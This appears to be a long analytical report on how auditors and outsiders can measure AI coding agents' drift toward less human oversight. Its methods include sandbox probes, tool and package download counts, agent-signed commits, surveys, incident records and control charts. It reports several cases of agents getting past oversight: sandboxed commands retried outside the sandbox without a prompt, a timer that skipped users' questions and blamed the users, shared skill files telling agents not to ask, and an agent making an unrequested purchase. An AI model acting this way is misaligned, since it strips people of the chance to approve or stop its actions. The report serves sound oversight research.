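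The auditor should test what each action that runs can reach. Five probes would cover the main risks: writing a file outside the project, reading a dummy password, contacting a server that the auditor controls, deleting the project folder and changing the agent's own settings. The results should go in a separate column from the breadth score, because combining them into one number would let a tighter sandbox hide the removal of prompts, or the reverse.

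The probes need to run in each permission mode, because the mode can change what the sandbox allows. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. In auto mode, however, Claude can list the hosts a command needs, and if the classifier approves them, the sandbox allows access to them for that command only, without a person making the decision.

The auditor should also check what happens after the sandbox blocks a command. By default, Claude Code can retry the command outside the sandbox, and an existing permission rule can approve that retry without a prompt. A stricter setting turns these retries off. Even a command that stays inside the sandbox can still delete the folder it is working in.

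A record of prompts alone can miss commands that run outside the sandbox, as a bug from April shows. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.113 fixed the bug, which had let some commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user. An auditor who noted only that a command ran without a prompt could not have told these commands from ones that ran inside the sandbox.

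## What outsiders can measure without the developer's help

Anyone can install a product, read its documentation and changelog, and check its default settings. But the developer keeps the logs, so outsiders can't count delegated sessions, measure how long turns last or see which permission prompts users approved. For these, they rely on public evidence such as the tools developers publish for agents, code that names an agent as its author, download counts, agent requests to websites, surveys and incident reports.

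### Tools published for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Any agent that supports the protocol can use a server, so developers publish servers for others to download, and outsiders can list the published servers.

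Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 such tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Searches of GitHub and a registry called Smithery produced 73,338 candidate servers. Stein removed duplicates, had Claude discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that describe their tools, which left 19,388. Claude then sorted the tools into three classes:

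- **Perception tools** read data, for example by searching ticket listings or querying a database.
- **Reasoning tools** work on information without changing anything outside the agent, as calculators and planners do.
- **Action tools** edit files, send messages, move money or make other changes outside the agent.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers, and their labels matched Claude's choice of class 81% of the time.

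Many published tools may have no users, so Stein added monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software. These counts covered 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and the 42,498 tools on them.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. But action tools make up only 36% of published tools, and about half of published tools just read data. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so the trend mostly reflects programmers' agents. On Smithery, which counts uses of servers instead of downloads, the IT share was about 80%.

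General-purpose tools drove much of the rise. These let an agent work in an open environment, for example by controlling a web browser or running any command, whereas a narrow tool connects to one service. The general-purpose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads involved action tools. Among published servers, the general-purpose share stayed at about 21%, so the growth came from a change in what people downloaded. The boundary between general-purpose and narrow tools is blurry, and human labellers agreed with Claude on it only 72% of the time. The category also doesn't show what an agent did, since an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or to place an order.

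The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers, gives the starting share as 24% and doesn't explain the difference from the paper's 27%. The abstract of Stein's study on the institute's website also gives 27%. The summary probably uses an earlier version of the data, because several other figures differ too. It gives the share of servers showing signs of AI assistance as 29%, against 28% in the paper, and some of its series end in January 2026, a month before the paper's. The three-point difference is small compared with a rise of about 40 points, but anyone who took 24% as a baseline and calculated later values by the paper's method would overstate the growth by three points.

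### Why a download is not a call

A download shows that a computer fetched a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools or whether a person approved the calls. A programmer who keeps a copy can use it for months after one download, while a cloud agent that starts each task on a fresh machine may download the same server every time. If people moved their agents from laptops to fresh cloud machines, downloads would rise without any more calls. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers try out rather than which they use routinely.

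Registries count downloads of servers, not uses of their tools, so Stein also assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 1,000 people download a database server with eight perception tools and two action tools. Action tools then make up 20% of estimated use. If another 500 people download a browser server with four perception tools and 16 action tools, that share rises to 50%, although only a third of the downloads were for the browser server. These estimates would be the same even if none of the 1,500 people ever let an agent use an action tool.

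The top 13 servers on npm account for 79.3% of downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI for 42.9%, so misclassifying one of them could shift the whole series. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or, for newer servers, in February 2026, so the series can't show a server gaining action tools over time. Monthly downloads also grew from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the early and late figures probably describe different people, and changes in the series may partly reflect that shift.

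Even an exact count of calls would measure only agents' action space, which can grow while their autonomy stays the same. A rising action share is therefore a reason to check whether people still approve agents' actions, but it doesn't show that they have stopped.

Companies that route requests to many developers' models can measure actual tool calls more directly. Stein cites research showing that tool calling rose to about 15% of tokens by late 2025 on OpenRouter, one such marketplace.

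The main advantage of tracking published tools is early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude.ai in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. In a part of the study connected with UK financial authorities, Stein also found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

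Anyone continuing this series should publish the action share with and without the 13 largest servers. They should also publish a version that counts each download once, according to whether the server offers any action tool. If all three versions rise together, the trend doesn't depend on a few servers or on how many tools each one contains.

### Code that names an agent as its author

Programmers save their changes in units called commits and propose them to a project as pull requests. Coding agents often sign this work. The signature may be the account that made the commit, or a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Anyone can search public projects for these signatures and calculate the share of work that carries them.

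Outsiders' counts of commits by AI coding agents depend heavily on which signatures they search for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. They found 28,154 commits made by Claude Code's own account by late 2025. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone had found 3.3% of the commits.

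Commits and pull requests also give nearly opposite rankings of coding agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, an existing dataset, but only 843 signed commits in the archive. Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 signed commits. Codex's cloud service submits its work as pull requests. Projects often combine the commits in a pull request when they accept it, which removes the agent's name. Claude Code usually signs its commits directly. If a team switched from Claude Code to Codex, its signed commits could fall sharply even if it delegated as much work as before.

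Agents are signing a growing share of commits. Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one agent-signed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. The agents' share of commits in those projects, excluding other bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 1,226 established projects, where Claude Code's share grew from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. Both samples include only projects that agents eventually contributed to, and some of those had not yet adopted agents in the early months. Part of each rise therefore comes from new adoption rather than heavier use by existing adopters.

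Searches for signatures produce few false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Every sampled match on an agent's account was correct, as were 90.5% of matches on commit messages in the 2026 data. A project's agent configuration files are weaker evidence. Of the projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit signed by Claude.

Nobody knows how much these searches miss, because unsigned agent work looks like human work. Signatures also depend on settings, since users can replace Claude Code's signature and turn off Cursor's. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code changed its default for adding Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A jump in signed commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than more delegation, so an audit of each release should record the signature default as well as the permission mode.

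Software that detects agents' commits without relying on signatures isn't accurate enough to measure a trend. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits and trained detectors to find the agents' work, which made up 5.9% of the test set. The most precise detector found about half of the agents' commits, but two thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 88, of which about 29 would be correct. Counting every flagged commit as an agent's would put the agents' share at 8.8% instead of 5.9%. Some of the commits labelled human may be unsigned agent work, so the detector may be somewhat better than this suggests.

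The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same period. If Anthropic shortened Claude's messages, the estimate would fall even if Claude wrote as much code as before. One detector, trained on data from June 2025 and then left unchanged, became much worse at recognising Copilot by May 2026 and had largely recovered by August. This may be because Copilot's standard message templates became rarer and then returned.

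*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% on a measure that combines missed and false matches. Its classifier only had to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request, which is easier than detecting whether an agent had written it at all.

A commit made under manual approval can carry the same signature as one made in auto mode, so a signature can't show how closely anyone supervised the work. Pull requests give some evidence of review after the agent has finished. According to Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, part of an index of 35 coding agents, a person other than the author reviewed 20% of sampled Codex pull requests before the project accepted them. The median time to acceptance was about eight minutes without a human review and four hours with one.

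Amplifying also reports that only 2.9% of accepted Codex pull requests had any review on record, in a count that can include reviews by bots. Including bots should make the count higher than the 20% figure, so the two methods probably cover different pull requests or define a review differently. An outsider could follow either figure over time but shouldn't combine them. Both also miss people who read the agent's code and then accept their own pull request without recording a review.

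### Package downloads

Download counts for the agent itself are the easiest public signal to collect. npm publishes them for Codex, and an outsider can record them daily. They measure how often computers download the agent, which may have little to do with how many people use it or how much work they delegate to it.

Between 30 April and 6 May 2026, daily npm downloads of Codex jumped from around a million or less to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back. Amplifying attributes the spike to automated traffic around a release, for example from build systems that install software each time they run, but it infers this from the shape of the spike and has not confirmed the cause. The spike accounts for about 201 million (44%) of Codex's 456 million downloads by late August. On a chart of cumulative downloads, it would look like a sudden and permanent gain in users.

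Release frequency also affects download counts. If 100,000 computers each fetch every new version, two releases a week produce 200,000 downloads and five produce 500,000, with no new users. Conversely, if a company moves its main installer away from npm, npm downloads fall even if use is growing.

A four-week median of weekly downloads is safer than an average, because a one-week spike barely moves the median but inflates the average for a month. Downloads are most useful where the registry breaks them down by version. They can then show how quickly a release brings a new default to people's computers, unless the company controls that default from its servers.

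### Web traffic from agents

Website operators can count the requests that agents make. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) studied AI search agents using request logs from the server that hosted the pages they fetched. The logs record what an agent requests and how it handles failures, and they help show how long it keeps a page. The study found that search agents reuse processed pages across accounts, so one request may serve several people. If a search company kept pages longer, requests would fall even if people searched as much as before.

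Most of this traffic is also weak evidence of delegation, because using a search agent to answer a question is usually advisory use. A better indicator would be the share of changes on a site, such as orders, bookings and posts, that agents make. An online shop could calculate this from its records, but only for its own customers.

To measure agent traffic, a website operator first has to recognise the agents. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, has described "signed agents", which identify themselves cryptographically. *FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) investigate fingerprinting, which aims to recognise agents from the characteristics of their visits. An agent working in its user's own browser may be especially hard to tell from the user. Operators should report signed and fingerprinted traffic separately. Otherwise, agent traffic would appear to grow when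 more agents began to sign their requests, even with no change in the number of visits.

### Surveys

Surveys can cover work that leaves no public trace, such as a company's private code, and can include direct questions about supervision. Stein cites a 2025 survey of people who build or run agents, in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Repeating that question each year would give outsiders a rough measure of how long agents run before a person intervenes.

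Small samples make such a trend hard to detect. The survey had 306 respondents, but only 86 of them had deployed agents. If the 68% refers to those 86, chance alone could move it by about ten points either way. Two surveys of that size would reliably reveal only changes of about 14 points or more.

Stein notes that surveys often fail to separate the use of agents from the use of language models in general. If a survey asks "Do you use AI agents?", reported use may therefore rise just because the term becomes fashionable. It would be better to ask whether, in the past week, software changed a file or sent a message for the respondent, and whether the respondent approved it first.

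Survey questions also can't show much growth once nearly everyone answers yes. In a 2023 GitHub survey cited by Khosravani and Mockus, for example, 92% of 500 American developers said they used AI coding tools. Khosravani and Mockus also warn that people may give the answers they think sound good. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' permissions survey, described earlier, seem to have overstated how careful they were for this reason.

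### Collections of incident reports

Unlike download counts, incident reports can show what an agent did when nobody stopped it. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 cases from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They classified 242 of the cases (34.8%) as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead and the person mainly delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently classified the same 139 incidents and agreed closely on autonomy.

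Classifying each year's new incidents in the same way would give an indicator, but it would reflect changes in press coverage as well as in agents' behavior, since journalists may look for similar failures after a spectacular one. The collections are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared incidents whose titles contained the word "agent", 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. If incidents had entered the two collections independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, of which the collections held 30. Both probably draw on some of the same news coverage, so the real total is likely to be higher.

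Incident counts also depend on the search method. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, compared with the 695 they analysed. If a team improved its search from one year to the next, it would find more incidents even if the number of failures stayed the same.

Reports also rarely describe approval requirements or permissions consistently, which is why Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy. Auditors can still use single cases to decide what to test. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An auditor can add a test in which the user asks only for information and a purchase is one click away.

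### How the signals compare

The table ranks the six signals from 1 (best) to 6 in each column. In the last column, 1 marks the signal that is hardest to distort. The ranks are judgements, and neighbouring ones could reasonably swap places.

| Signal | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Ease of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 1: private work too | 5: months | 6: a new sample each time | 1: fairly stable if the wording stays fixed |
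| Tool downloads | 2: many agents, mostly programmers' | 3: about a month | 3: a model must classify the tools | 5: a few servers dominate |
| Signed code | 3: public projects only | 4: weeks, or months for a full archive | 2: simple searches | 2: signature defaults change |
| Package downloads | 4: one product at a time | 2: days | 1: free public counts | 6: one burst can swamp a year |
| Agent web traffic | 5: one site at a time | 1: immediate for the operator | 5: needs access to many sites' logs | 4: agents may go unrecognised |
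| Incident collections | 6: only what people report | 6: often months | 4: researchers must read each report | 3: press attention varies |

Signed code is the closest substitute for measuring the delegated share, but it covers only public programming projects. Tool downloads can suggest that agents are acting more and reading less, but not how much work people hand over. A website's logs can show the delegated share of its orders or posts if the operator can recognise agents.

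There is almost no public data on run length, but outsiders can ask about it in surveys or use session logs that developers choose to publish, like those Baumann and colleagues collected. For approvals, the nearest substitutes are survey answers and the share of agents' pull requests that a person reviewed, but a review of finished code comes too late to stop an agent's actions along the way. Outsiders can test defaults directly. Incident reports can suggest which actions to add to that test, and package downloads by version can show how many computers have fetched a release with a new default.

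## Separating decided changes from unplanned drift

A rise in an indicator doesn't by itself show whether anyone decided on it. To find out, analysts plot the indicator and every product change on the same time axis and check whether the indicator jumped at a release or climbed between releases. They split any climb into changes in the mix of users and changes in users' behaviour, then test the result by comparing groups of users and by running identical tasks on old and new versions. Finally, they search the company's records for a decision that named the rise as a goal.

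### One time axis for every change

The time axis should mark releases, changes of default, model swaps and price changes, because any of them can move an indicator. In Claude Code, these changes can come a day apart. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *v2.1.197*, Claude Sonnet 5 became the default model on 30 June 2026, at a promotional price until the end of August. The next day's notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, announce that subagents now run in the background by default while Claude keeps working. If agent-hours rose in the first week of July, the new model, the price or the background subagents could be the cause.

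Official notes can also omit the most important change. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a third-party release record, lists new internal controls for "AFK" (away from keyboard) detection. These controls probably belonged to the timer that let Claude continue when nobody answered its questions, which Anthropic made optional in version 2.1.200. Thariq, the Claude Code engineer who added the timer, said on Hacker News that it should have been in the changelog and off by default. An axis built only from the changelog would have missed the timer's introduction and shown only that it later became optional.

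An announced date may also be wrong for some users. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a staff member told a user that recent builds no longer skipped unanswered questions. The user tested three cases on a build from June 2026 that should have included the fix. Each time, Cursor skipped the questions and reported to the agent that the user had skipped them, so a count based on the transcripts would have attributed the timer's skips to the user. The axis needs both the announced date and the date on which a test first confirmed the change.

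### Steps and slopes

A jump in the indicator at a release (a step) suggests that something the company shipped caused the change. A gradual climb between releases (a slope) suggests that users changed their habits or that the mix of users changed. Often both happen at once, and comparing averages before and after a release then overstates the release's effect.

Suppose the share of sessions on auto-approval was 30%, 31%, 32% and 33% in the four weeks before a release and 40%, 41%, 42% and 43% in the four weeks after. The average rose by ten points. But the share was already rising a point a week, and at that pace it would have averaged 35.5% after the release instead of 41.5%. The release therefore accounts for six points and the existing trend for four.

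Staged rollouts can make a decided change look like drift. If a quarter of users get a new default each week, and their auto-approval rate jumps from 20% to 40% when they get it, the overall rate climbs by five points a week for four weeks. The company can reveal the jump by measuring time for each user from the day that user got the new default, which requires keeping the rollout dates. The public note on background subagents describes them as "previously a gradual rollout", so 1 July marks the end of that rollout, and outsiders don't know when it began.

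A step can also occur without any change to the software. The end of Sonnet 5's promotional price, for example, could have changed how much work people gave their agents on 1 September.

### Splitting a slope into mix and behaviour

In this invented example, the share of sessions on auto-approval rises from 26% to 34%.

| | Rate among new users | Rate among experienced users | New / experienced share of sessions | Overall rate |
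|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 40% | 70 / 30 | 26% |
| After | 22% | 46% | 50 / 50 | 34% |

With the new mix and the old rates, the overall figure would be half of 20% plus half of 40%, or 30%. That is four points above the original 26%, so the mix accounts for four points of the eight-point rise. The new rates raise the figure from 30% to 34%, so behaviour accounts for the other four.

The split depends slightly on which change is applied first. If the rates change first, the overall figure goes from 26% to 29.2%, which gives 3.2 points to behaviour and 4.8 to the mix. Averaging the two orders, the same calculation that separated shifts between products from changes within them, gives 3.6 and 4.4. Using one order or the average works, but a company that switched between them from one quarter to the next could make behaviour appear to change when it hadn't.

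The more serious problem is that a "mix" effect can consist of people changing their habits. Suppose a product keeps the same 100 users, who each run the same number of sessions. At first 70 are new and 30 are experienced. By the end, 20 of the new users have become experienced, and their auto-approval rate has risen from 20% to 40%. The calculation attributes the resulting four-point rise in the average to the mix, although nobody joined or left and the whole rise came from those 20 people supervising less.

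Grouping users by sign-up date solves this because that date never changes. A shift between sign-up groups then means that different people are using the product. A rise in autonomy within a group means that its members have changed their behavior or that the less autonomous ones have left. Following the same accounts over time distinguishes these two explanations, which Anthropic's figures on auto-approval by user experience, described earlier, can't do.

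Changes in the mix of work can also shift the overall auto-approval rate. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it and running pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If users auto-approved 30% of fixing sessions and 50% of all others, the fall in fixing alone would raise the overall rate by 2.8 percentage points.

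Comparing similar sessions can greatly change the measured size of an effect. In the same data, a typical prompt from an expert led to 140% more actions than one from a novice. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9%, which compounds to about 41%.

But controls can also remove the drift that a reviewer is trying to find. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over those seven months. If people were handing over bigger tasks, they were using Claude Code differently, and holding task value fixed would hide part of that change. The reviewer should therefore calculate the trend with and without the control for task value.

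### Comparing groups and repeating tasks

When a change is rolled out in stages, users who don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group. Auto mode, for example, became the default on the personal and Team plans about six weeks before it reached Enterprise. Suppose the share of sessions without approval prompts rose from 40% to 70% on the personal and Team plans and from 30% to 35% on Enterprise over the same weeks. If we take the five-point rise on Enterprise as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, the estimated effect of the new default is 25 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

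The estimate is reliable only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. On 7 August, a week before the new default, Anthropic stopped charging users on the personal and Team plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's automated check consumes, while Enterprise customers kept paying. The 25 points would therefore combine the effects of the new default and the lower price, and only data from the week between the two changes could help separate them.

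Groups that chose a setting are a poorer comparison. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This figure is an unreliable estimate of the new default's effect because the article appeared a week before the switch. The auto mode sessions therefore came from people or organisations that had opted in, and they may already have been giving Claude longer tasks. The same problem applies to Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests.

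Random assignment avoids this problem. A company could keep the old default for a random 5% of new accounts and compare them with the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* shows that such a test can detect a difference even with few people. In its initial sample, 34 participants were assigned to approve an agent's actions one by one and 16 to write permission policies in advance. The policies blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's unauthorised activity, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points, which establishes the direction of the difference but leaves its size very uncertain.

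Permission rules may also affect how people treat the prompts that remain. In the full sample, policy writers approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt, compared with 40.3% among people approving each action. This analysis was exploratory, and the two groups saw different prompts because the policies had already settled some cases. A company that makes rules easier to write should check whether people also refuse the remaining prompts less often.

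To separate the effects of product changes from changes in user behavior, the company can run identical tasks on the old and new versions with a scripted user. If the model and the software changed together, the company needs to test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new software. The invented figures below show how many questions the agent asked per task.

| | Old model | New model |
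|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| New software | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Here the new model reduces questions by 0.5 per task and the new software by 0.1. If questions in real use fell by 0.8 per task, about 0.2 of that drop comes from other causes, such as users writing clearer requests.

The tasks should include vague requests, since those prompt the most useful questions. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Opus 4.7 can work through ambiguous tasks with less direction than Opus 4.6, a difference that fully specified tasks would miss. The test also has to hold constant the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes Opus 4.8 as more autonomous than earlier models, but says that at low and medium effort it limits itself to what the user asked for. A new default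 effort level could therefore raise autonomy even if the model and permissions stay the same.

### Searching the record for a goal

These comparisons can show what caused a rise, but establishing that somebody intended it requires a record, such as a release proposal, launch review or experiment plan. An experiment plan in which success meant fewer approval prompts per session would show that less human involvement was a goal, but one in which the only goal was faster responses would not. The record must also predate the rise, because a reason written afterwards may only justify what happened.

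The question timer shows why the date of an explanation matters. Thariq explained that Claude's questions had begun to block long jobs and that internal feedback on his change had been good, which describes a deliberate reduction in waiting for people. But he gave this explanation after users had complained. Unless an earlier internal document records the same aim, the change counts as unplanned, even though an engineer built it on purpose. Outsiders can't see internal documents, so they should report "no public record found" instead of "unplanned".

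Thariq also said that he hadn't designed the question tool as a safety gate, though it had become one for some users. A search of the record can miss changes to such features, because a team that doesn't regard a feature as oversight won't mention oversight when changing it. For each change that reduces waiting, the reviewer should also find out whether users had come to rely on the wait, for example from support requests.

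### Claude Code in mid-2026

A growing share of Claude Code users wrote rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and that trend later became a reason for a decision. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule, with the share rising by about a percentage point a week, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

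Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who had given Claude nearly unrestricted use of the shell could be about 24% or about 48%.

Manual approval was still the default while these rules accumulated, so the August change of default can't have caused the growth. The growth looks gradual and caused by users. But Anthropic published one growth rate and no weekly series, so the growth could include a sudden jump at a particular release.

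The share of users with a rule also exaggerates how fast habits are changing, because a rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it. If the same people kept using Claude Code, a rise of one point a week would mean that about 2% of those without a rule wrote one each week. That rate could fall while the share kept rising. New rules per active user each week would show current behaviour better. The 62% figure has the same weakness. The 25% figure doesn't, because it counts sessions, but Anthropic gives no trend for it.

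Anthropic also did not separate changes in behaviour from changes in the mix of users. Newcomers have had less time to write rules, so a wave of sign-ups would lower the share and a slowdown would raise it. Calculating the share separately for each month's sign-ups would show whether established users kept adding rules.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks, which some developers were already doing. The August announcement named longer-running autonomous work as a benefit and cited the allow-rules as evidence that manual review had become habitual. The rise caused by the new default was therefore planned. The earlier spread of allow-rules was unplanned as far as the public record shows, since no published decision aimed to have half of users write them.

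Other companies and customers moved in the same direction. OpenAI said it introduced Auto-review in Codex partly because its own staff were using overly broad rules. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had built his own substitute before auto mode existed, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of Claude's actions and a person decided the sensitive ones over Slack. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were moving towards bypassing checks altogether. These customers made their own decisions, so the same session can count as planned change at Gusto and as drift in Anthropic's total.

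The new default affected users differently depending on how far they had already drifted.

| Earlier habit | Human approval under the new default | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved each command | Ends for most commands | Added |
| Had a rule for all Python commands | Already absent for Python, ends for most others | Added, because auto mode sets such broad rules aside |
| Had saved bypass as the default mode | Already absent | None unless the user accepts the offer to switch |

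The August step would therefore understate the total loss of human approval since the product launched, because users' rules had already removed some of it. But auto mode also gave people with broad rules a check they had lacked, and counting only the actions that ran without a person would miss that improvement.

Drift also changed the standard for the decision. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is sensible for predicting harm, since real users do click through prompts, but it sets a lower standard as users become less careful. A review should also compare the new default with attentive approval and consider ways to restore attention, such as making broad rules expire. Otherwise each round of drift makes the next reduction in oversight easier to justify.

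### Cases that fit neither label

Some effects of a release are foreseen but not sought. A fall in clarifying questions under auto mode may be one, since Anthropic documents that the mode discourages them. The August announcement gives the aims as fewer interruptions for approval and longer unattended work, and it doesn't mention clarifying questions. "Unplanned" would be the wrong label for such a fall because it wouldn't have surprised the company, but the public record doesn't show that anybody weighed the loss, as "planned" would imply.

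A useful test is whether the team would have considered the release a failure without the effect. Anthropic could still have called auto mode a success if it had removed the prompts but Claude had asked as many questions as before. By that test the fall in questions was unsought, although someone must have written the instruction behind it and an internal document may give its purpose. Such effects need their own label, along with the size the company expected. If the company predicted a 10% fall in questions, a fall of that size needs little investigation, but a 50% fall includes 40 percentage points of drift, even though the company foresaw the direction.

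Model updates raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists task scope among the behaviours that often need adjusting and warns that the model may add steps nobody requested. It suggests an instruction to limit the work to what the user asked for, but the same instruction tells the model to make routine judgment calls itself and check in only in certain cases. A product team that adds it to prevent extra work could therefore also reduce how many questions the model asks, and would have to measure both extra work and questions.

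When a company builds on another company's model, it also matters which of them decided on a change. Anthropic advises developers using Opus 4.8 to add features such as an auto mode and to require fewer interactions from their users. A company that follows this advice has decided to make its product more autonomous. Another company might switch to Opus 4.8 only because the model finds more bugs, and then see its agent ask fewer questions. Anthropic knew that the model was more autonomous, but nobody at the second company decided that its product should be, so the rise is unplanned for that product, although the company could have foreseen it from Anthropic's guide.

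Autonomy can also rise with no event on the time axis, while the settings, the model and the number of approval prompts all stay the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration or policy suggests. The paper recommends approval latency, the time a person takes to answer a prompt, as one piece of evidence. A steady fall in that time across releases would be worth investigating, although people also answer familiar commands faster without being careless.

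The instruction that reduces oversight may come from neither the company nor the user. People share "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found that about one in seventeen public skills contain instructions to skip some form of human control. These instructions spread mostly through a few widely copied skills, and people who copy them rarely edit that text. A user who installs a skill for its other instructions can lose a checkpoint without choosing to, so the time axis should include popular skills and the dates on which they changed.

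## Setting baselines and the levels that trigger a review

Working out whether anyone decided on a rise in an indicator takes staff time, so a company can't do it for every small movement. It needs a rule, written in advance, that sets a baseline and a trigger for starting. Factories have long used both to notice changes in a production process, through methods known as statistical process control. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003), a chapter of an engineering handbook linked to the US standards agency NIST, describes this as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously. For drift toward autonomy, the hard part is choosing which earlier period to compare with.

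### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline is a period that never changes, such as the eight weeks before a particular release. A moving baseline is recalculated as new data comes in, for example as the average of the previous four weeks.

Moving baselines hide slow drift, although they are convenient because the comparison is always with something close to the current product and nobody has to defend an old reference period. Suppose the share of sessions on full auto-approval rises by 0.3 percentage points a week. The previous four weeks lie two and a half weeks back on average, so their average is always 0.75 points below the current value. The gap is still 0.75 points after a year, when the share has risen by almost 16 points.

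A comparison with the same week a year earlier would show the full 16-point difference, so a moving baseline can still reveal drift if it lags far enough behind. But few agent products have a year of comparable data. Copilot's Autopilot and Claude Code's auto mode, for example, both appeared in March 2026.

Routine updates can also hide drift by moving the baseline along with it. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, recommend regularly checking the baseline against recent data that set off no alarm, and updating it if the process appears stable. This makes sense in a factory, where equipment wears and outdated limits cause false alarms. But slow drift in autonomy mostly sets off no alarm, so a company that updated its baseline this way every quarter would gradually absorb the drift. It should change the baseline only by a recorded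 decision, and keep the old one.

The baseline period must also be free of drift. In an invented example, a company uses a 20-week baseline in which the share climbs from 26% by 0.3 points a week, with random variation of about one point. The climb raises the standard deviation, a measure of variation, from one point to two. An alarm line set three standard deviations above the average would then sit near 35%. A stable baseline at 26% would have put it at 29%. If the climb continued, the share would not reach the higher line for another eleven weeks. Plotting the baseline data before using them would show the climb.

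### The three-sigma chart and the cumulative sum

The standard tool of process control is a chart with lines three standard deviations above and below the baseline. A point outside the lines prompts an investigation. Because the chart treats each week separately, it is good at catching sudden jumps but poor at catching slow climbs. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* warns that a process may have a problem even if every point stays inside the lines, for example if 25 points in a row fall above the average and the next five fall below it.

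A cumulative sum adds up the small deviations that a three-sigma chart ignores. Each week, the analyst calculates z(t), the distance between the indicator and the baseline in standard deviations, and updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h. Every week, the analyst subtracts a constant allowance, k, so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The total shrinks if the indicator falls back to its baseline, but it can't go below zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, k is usually half the size of the shift that the analyst wants to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. The chapter's example uses k = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation, and h = 5.

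The table applies those settings to an invented indicator with a baseline of 26% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The indicator rises by 0.3 points a week, with no random variation.

| Week | Share | z | Cumulative sum S | Points above the previous four weeks' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 26.6% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
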